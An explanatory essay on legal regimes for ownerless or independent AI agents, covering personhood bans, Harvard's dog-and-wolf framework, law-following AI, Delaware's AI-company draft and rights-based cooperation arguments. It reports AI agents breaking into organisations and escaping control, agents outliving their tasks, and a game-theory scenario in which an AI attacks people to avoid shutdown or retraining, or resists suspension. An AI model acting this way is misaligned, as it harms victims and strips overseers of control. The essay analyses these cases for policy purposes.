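The organisations that AI models broke into during the 2026 tests could find a developer to sue, but subscribers overcharged by the ownerless newsletter would find nobody. The released AI bookkeeper's client would know that the AI took the £40,000, but no court would accept it as a defendant. Several writers have proposed rules for independent AI, but they disagree about whether such rules would help victims or mostly help firms avoid existing law.

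### One regime in which people always answer

If the law firmly refuses to treat AI as a person, it may not need separate rules for independent AI. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) defend this view in *The Rights Monster* by distinguishing two kinds of legal person. Natural persons, such as human beings, have rights because they deserve them, while juristic persons, such as companies, have rights because it is useful for them to own things and make contracts.

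Hoel and Aguirre think that a natural person has to be a lasting subject of good and bad experiences. They argue that current AI is probably not conscious. They also think that even if it were, it would have the wrong kind of consciousness, and that this problem gets worse as leading systems come to work like swarms.

They oppose making AI a juristic person because they expect small rights to lead to large ones. People sympathise more easily with an AI than with a company, and an AI can argue for its own rights. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that the purpose of rights is freedom from control, so giving AI rights means losing control of it. If AIs could vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

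Hoel and Aguirre therefore want a natural person to control every AI system. They also want owners to register their systems and courts to be able to examine how a system reached its decisions, so that firms can't use AI to avoid responsibility. They add that developers should choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

By one count, at least four US states already prohibit AI personhood, and Kentucky may join them. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability.

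Firms' behaviour in court gives legislators some reason for suspicion. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, reports that when a mother sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, the company argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that it provided a service, not a product. The judge accepted neither argument, but either could have defeated at least part of the claim. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argues that robot rights would resemble corporate rights, which have mostly weakened workers, consumers and voters, and that talk of them could protect today's AI industry from legal accountability.

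The slippery slope is less certain than Hoel and Aguirre suggest. Companies have been juristic persons for centuries and have gained many rights, but they still can't vote in general elections. More seriously, a ban on AI personhood doesn't provide anyone who can be held responsible. The newsletter's subscribers would be no better off if their state had declared that software is not a person. Registration would help if the owner had registered the agent, but people who mean to abandon an agent are the least likely to register it.

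A ban would also settle the bookkeeper's status regardless of what the bookkeeper is like. Hoel and Aguirre hope to avoid that problem by keeping AI unconscious, but this works only if every developer cooperates. If one developer built a conscious AI anyway, a court would have to treat it as property under the ban.

### The canine framework

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard would instead sort AI systems much as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort systems by how much risk each poses and whether a person or organisation can answer for it.

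| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| High danger | Pit bull: software that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

The Pomeranian is based on New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners they could take a share of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. The city is responsible for correcting such mistakes and compensating anyone they harm. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but they too have owners who can pay. Medieval people mostly tolerated foxes and killed wolves. Both responses were practical ways of managing risk, so the framework doesn't require a court to decide whether an AI is conscious or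 deserves blame.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock explains how an AI could end up with no one responsible for it. A person's agent might create other agents, which create more, until nobody can trace a harm back through thousands of layers. Other agents keep running after their task has ended. Weinstock proposes a digital tag that identifies an agent's owner, like a dog collar. A bank could block untagged agents from its website, and a shop could let them browse but not buy. He compares this to the story that wolves domesticated themselves by behaving well at the edge of the village, where people fed them.

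The collar is the most useful part of the proposal because a bank can refuse an unmarked agent without finding out who owns it. An agent could steal or rent a collar, though, so the bank would also have to check that the named owner accepts responsibility.

The categories are less reliable, because they combine the question of whether anyone can control a system with the question of whether anyone can answer for it. Weinstock's example of a fox is the coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer. He says it had no owner, but an operator had given it its task. Farrar's example of a wolf is the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They had escaped control but were still OpenAI's agents, so by the framework's own test they were escaped pit bulls.

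The mistake matters because a developer whose agent has escaped could avoid liability by persuading a court to treat the agent like a wild wolf, which has no keeper. The Animals Act denies that excuse to the keeper of an escaped tiger, and a law on AI could deny it to developers.

### Legal duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes restricting what an agent will do, whereas the collar restricts where it can go. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that obey them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law.

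Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read laws and reason about them, so a future agent could look up the relevant law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They cite the invention of the company as a precedent, since it also made a new kind of actor subject to the law.

Their best example is government, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. Suppose a minister tells an AI agent at the tax office to search the records of opposition politicians for anything embarrassing. A human official might refuse, but an agent built only to be loyal would carry out the search in minutes. The politicians might never learn of it, and might be unable to sue if they did. An agent that refused illegal orders would protect them in either case.

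This proposal does little for someone whom an agent has already harmed. A duty to obey the law doesn't give the agent money to compensate the victim, so O'Keefe and colleagues offer it as a supplement to the liability of developers and users, not a replacement. People would also have to decide which laws the agent must follow. In the 1850s, American law punished people who helped slaves escape, and an agent that rigorously obeyed it would have refused to help. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which reduces this danger in a decent legal system but not in an unjust one.

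Developers could give the independent AI bookkeeper a strong desire to obey the law, but it could give up that desire because it can revise its goals. If they made the desire permanent, the AI would be safer but less free, and on Hakli and Mäkelä's view it would not be responsible for acting on the desire.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that AI agents will in practice be subject to law whatever their official status, because their actions will either comply with it or break it. But he also expects agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law. A duty to obey the law would then constrain them less, since they could influence what it required.

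### Incorporating an AI

Limited personhood might give the bookkeeper's client a way to recover the money, which neither the collar nor the duty to obey provides. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can grant separately to solve practical problems. For example, a court could let an AI own money and be sued without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The client could then claim the £40,000 from the bookkeeper's own account.

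Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the largest US companies, is considering a proposal that sounds similar. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage the business, and the AIC could own property and take part in lawsuits in its own name. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, either a person or an ordinary Delaware business, who would have to supply enough capital and replenish it as needed.

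In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support creating the entity because AI agents will do business whatever legislators want, and a legal form gives victims a definite target for their claims. Without one, they say, the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. For the first 30 months, AICs would exist only as supervised tests. They would have to keep a log and tell customers that they were dealing with a temporary test company, and officials could suspend them.

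John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on companies provide about a third of the state's revenue, and that she described a new type of company as a "huge benefit" to it.

The draft also deals with the problem Ayres and Balkin raised about wrongs that depend on intention. It presumes that an AI agent intended whatever it did and any consequences an ordinarily careful person would have foreseen. A customer misled by an AIC would therefore not have to prove what was going on inside the model.

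However, the AIC would not suit an independent AI. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", which would exclude a bookkeeper that sets its own. An AIC that lost its owner would also have to close. The AIC is meant for agents that already have a principal, and it appeals to that principal mainly as protection from liability. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lead drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that people would form an AIC, like any limited liability company, so that owners are not automatically liable for its debts.

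The owner would lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud, wilfully breaking the law, or letting the AIC do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. Otherwise, an owner whose AIC had enough capital would not be liable for its acts merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument. It is less clear what happens when an accident costs more than the AIC has. Under one provision, the owner is not personally liable for the AIC's debts. Another requires the owner to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. If a court applied the second provision to debts from an accident, the owner would have to pay and the protection would be worth little.

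Delaware's plan may change before it becomes law, if it ever does. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. It also reported that the bill would exempt many records of the tests from public disclosure, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn from them. The tests are supposed to show whether AICs are safe. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has asked the state's governor for documents about the plan.

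### Splitting a business into thinly funded entities

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank objects on economic grounds to giving AI systems limited liability. Legal Theory Blog published his summary as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them, each with little money.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose an owner with £10 million uses AI agents to control the heating in 100 blocks of flats. About once in ten years, an agent turns off the heating in one block during a frost, and the burst pipes cause £2 million of damage. Monitoring that costs £50,000 a year would prevent this. The owner can run everything through one company or set up 100 AI entities with £100,000 each:

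| | One company | 100 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Money available for a claim | £10 million | £100,000 |
| Victims receive | £2 million | £100,000 |
| Victims go without | Nothing | £1.9 million |
| Owner's average loss per year | £200,000 | £10,000 |

The single company would pay for the monitoring, because £50,000 is less than £200,000. After the split, the owner would save money by doing without it. A law requiring every entity to hold £100,000 would not help, because each already does.

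Zucca also argues that many entities are likely to run on the same model. Suppose a faulty update turns off the heating in all 100 blocks on the same night. The damage is £200 million but the owner's total capital is £10 million, so £190 million of it goes uncompensated whether or not the owner had split the business. Insurance normally works because accidents happen to different customers at different times, and an insurer that expected one claim every ten years could not pay a hundred at once.

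The developer is in the best position to prevent a failure of this kind, but Zucca says current liability rules make it bear only a small fraction of the harm. He argues that the developer would need to bear nearly all the loss that the businesses using its model can't pay, which in this example is £190 million. If nobody can observe how carefully it works, it should bear the full £200 million. For comparison, banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. That rule has a different purpose, but 5 per cent of £190 million would be only £9.5 million.

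He also warns against borrowing the rule that insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. If the shared failure happened once in 500 years, a developer could ignore it and still meet that standard. Making the failure ten times rarer would not reduce the capital the developer had to hold, so the developer would gain little from the extra safety work.

Zucca leaves open the possibility of limited liability for AI entities. He would add together the liabilities of entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models and require developers to hold capital to cover that liability. In the first example, adding the liabilities together would make all of the owner's £10 million available to the victims of the burst pipes, but only if a court could find out who controls the entities. A small developer could never hold £200 million, so the capital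 requirement might leave only the largest companies able to offer models for such work.

Delaware's draft addresses some of these concerns. It bars an AIC from owning another AIC and requires a committee to approve every test. But it measures capital separately for each AIC, and the ownership ban alone would not stop one owner from setting up many of them. The committee could refuse such applications during the tests, though that safeguard would disappear if AICs later became as easy to form as ordinary companies.

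### Rights as a reason to cooperate

So far, the case for personhood has been that it might help victims. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems the private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries would also make people safer from systems with goals of their own. The argument uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

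Suppose people and a powerful AI want different things. People might switch the AI off or retrain it, and the AI might attack them first to prevent this. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with the people's score first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Suppose that the AI can own things and that courts enforce its contracts. If trade adds 2 points for each side as long as both keep the peace, peace is worth 5 to each. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 4, so neither side has a reason to attack first.

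The rights don't guarantee peace, however. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Each side needs some reason to trust the other, and the AI would have little reason to trust a government that could cancel its rights at any time. The payoffs could also change as AI becomes more capable. If the AI could gain 8 by seizing everything people own, a trade agreement worth 5 would no longer restrain it. The argument is therefore weakest for the most capable AI, which people would have the most reason to fear.

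*personhood for digital minds is good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes another safety argument. If AIs could trade freely with everyone, their abilities would be spread more widely, and the few people who control AI would find it harder to impose their will. That might happen at first, but an AI that could copy itself and own property might also accumulate far more than any person could, which would concentrate power in the AI instead.

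Several well-known figures in AI safety, including Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* replies that American law already lets the government restrict fundamental rights to protect others, provided it follows a fair procedure. Even an AI with a right to go on existing could be suspended if its numerical settings and current state were saved so that it could start again later, though permanently deleting it would be harder to justify.

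This is a good reply to the legal worry, but it weakens the incentive Salib and Goldstein rely on. An AI that expected to be suspended forever would have as much reason to resist suspension as deletion. Regular reviews with a real chance of release would give it more reason to accept suspension.

### Where to draw the line

Separate rules for independent AI would have to define which systems they cover. Legislators could base the definition on whether a system has a human-like will, whether anyone can reach a person or organization it acts for, or how dangerous it is.

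A human-like will makes the most difference to whether an AI deserves blame, but it is the hardest property to verify. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* looks for evidence of agency, self-awareness and an understanding of other minds in current systems, and finds it "surprisingly inconclusive". A regulator could not rely on the AI's own answers, because a firm could train its model to talk like an independent being to shift blame away from the firm, or like a tool to make the model easier to sell.

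If a court wrongly decided that an ordinary agent had a will of its own, the firm behind it might escape liability and leave the victims with a defendant that had no money. Wrongly treating the bookkeeper as a tool would let its owner keep a person as property. The second mistake would be more serious, but the first is far more likely for now, since nobody has shown that any existing system has a will of its own.

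Danger is easier to measure, at least in part. A regulator can check whether an agent has access to money, medical equipment or a power grid, and can test what it does with them. But Hyperdimensional's 2024 post *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* shows how hard it is to set a threshold. A trading program that can't write a sentence may make millions of dollars in a day, and it isn't obvious whether it is more or less capable than a language model that can write poems about physics. A driver who relies on cruise control is using a system he doesn't understand in a high-stakes situation, yet the law readily holds him responsible.

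A firm could stay below a danger threshold by dividing one risky job among several agents that each looked harmless, or by connecting an agent to a bank account after the inspection. The regulator could also misjudge the danger, so that people were hurt for lack of a precaution or a hospital had to do without software that would have saved patients. More importantly, how dangerous a system is doesn't determine who should be responsible for the harm it causes. The law already has stricter rules for unusual dangers, and it could extend them to dangerous AI without creating a second regime.

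The lack of a reachable principal is a better boundary for separate rules, because the existing rules stop working there. A regulator can look up an agent's registration and find out who pays for its servers, but if it finds no owner, it can't be certain that none exists. If ownerless agents had their own liability and nobody else was responsible for them, a firm could avoid responsibility for a risky agent by routing its payments through anonymous companies to make the agent seem ownerless.

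That incentive disappears if having no owner brings only disadvantages. The law could allow a regulator to suspend any agent whose owner doesn't come forward, seize its money to compensate its victims, and pursue the owner later for the rest. A mistaken suspension would still do harm. If a clinic's registration had lapsed and the regulator suspended its booking agent, patients would miss appointments. But the clinic could identify itself and have the agent back within hours, as long as the regulator had stored the agent instead of deleting it.

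### Preparing rules without inviting evasion

Some people think legislators must act now. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the issue, told its June meeting that AI agents were already making transactions and that no clear party was accountable when they went wrong. The claim about accountability is too strong, because an agent's user or developer can usually be sued. It also isn't clear that an AI could take over a company without new legislation. Nay argued in 2023 that the laws of several states don't clearly prevent it, but according to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez thought an AI probably couldn't start a limited liability company in Delaware because the state's rules require "human touches".

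Hyperdimensional argues for patience. Nobody can foresee every way agents will interact with society, so a framework designed from scratch will contain mistakes that courts could have corrected case by case. Hyperdimensional would treat agents as tools whose users are normally responsible, and let judges adapt the law of agency as disputes arise. This is sensible for the weedkiller and most present systems, but it helps less with the newsletter, because judges can develop the law only when someone has a defendant to sue.

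Legislators can separate the two kinds of rule by asking whether a firm would be better off if its system fell into the new category. A firm would gain from turning its agent into an AIC, which would limit what the firm might have to pay, but not from having a regulator declare the agent ownerless and suspend it. Rules on collars, registration and suspension therefore carry little risk of evasion, and legislators can adopt them before an independent AI exists. Any rule that reduces someone's liability requires much better evidence that the system is independent, and the firm that would benefit should have to provide it.

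Victims of ownerless agents would still need compensation when the agent's own money ran out. AI developers could pay into a fund similar to Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance to compensate people injured by drivers nobody can trace. To avoid rewarding carelessness, the fund could charge more to developers whose models often turned up in ownerless agents, and recover its money from any owner it later found.

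Rights for an AI with a will of its own can wait longer, because rights granted too early would be hard to take back. By the time legislators noticed the mistake, people would have signed contracts with AI persons and invested in them, and the AIs might argue against losing their status. A ban like Kentucky's is easier to repeal. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, waiting is also risky, because an AI that expected never to have rights would have less reason to cooperate. A legislature could reduce that risk by stating in the ban what kind of evidence would lead it to reconsider, and by assigning the examination to someone who neither built the AI nor profits from the result.
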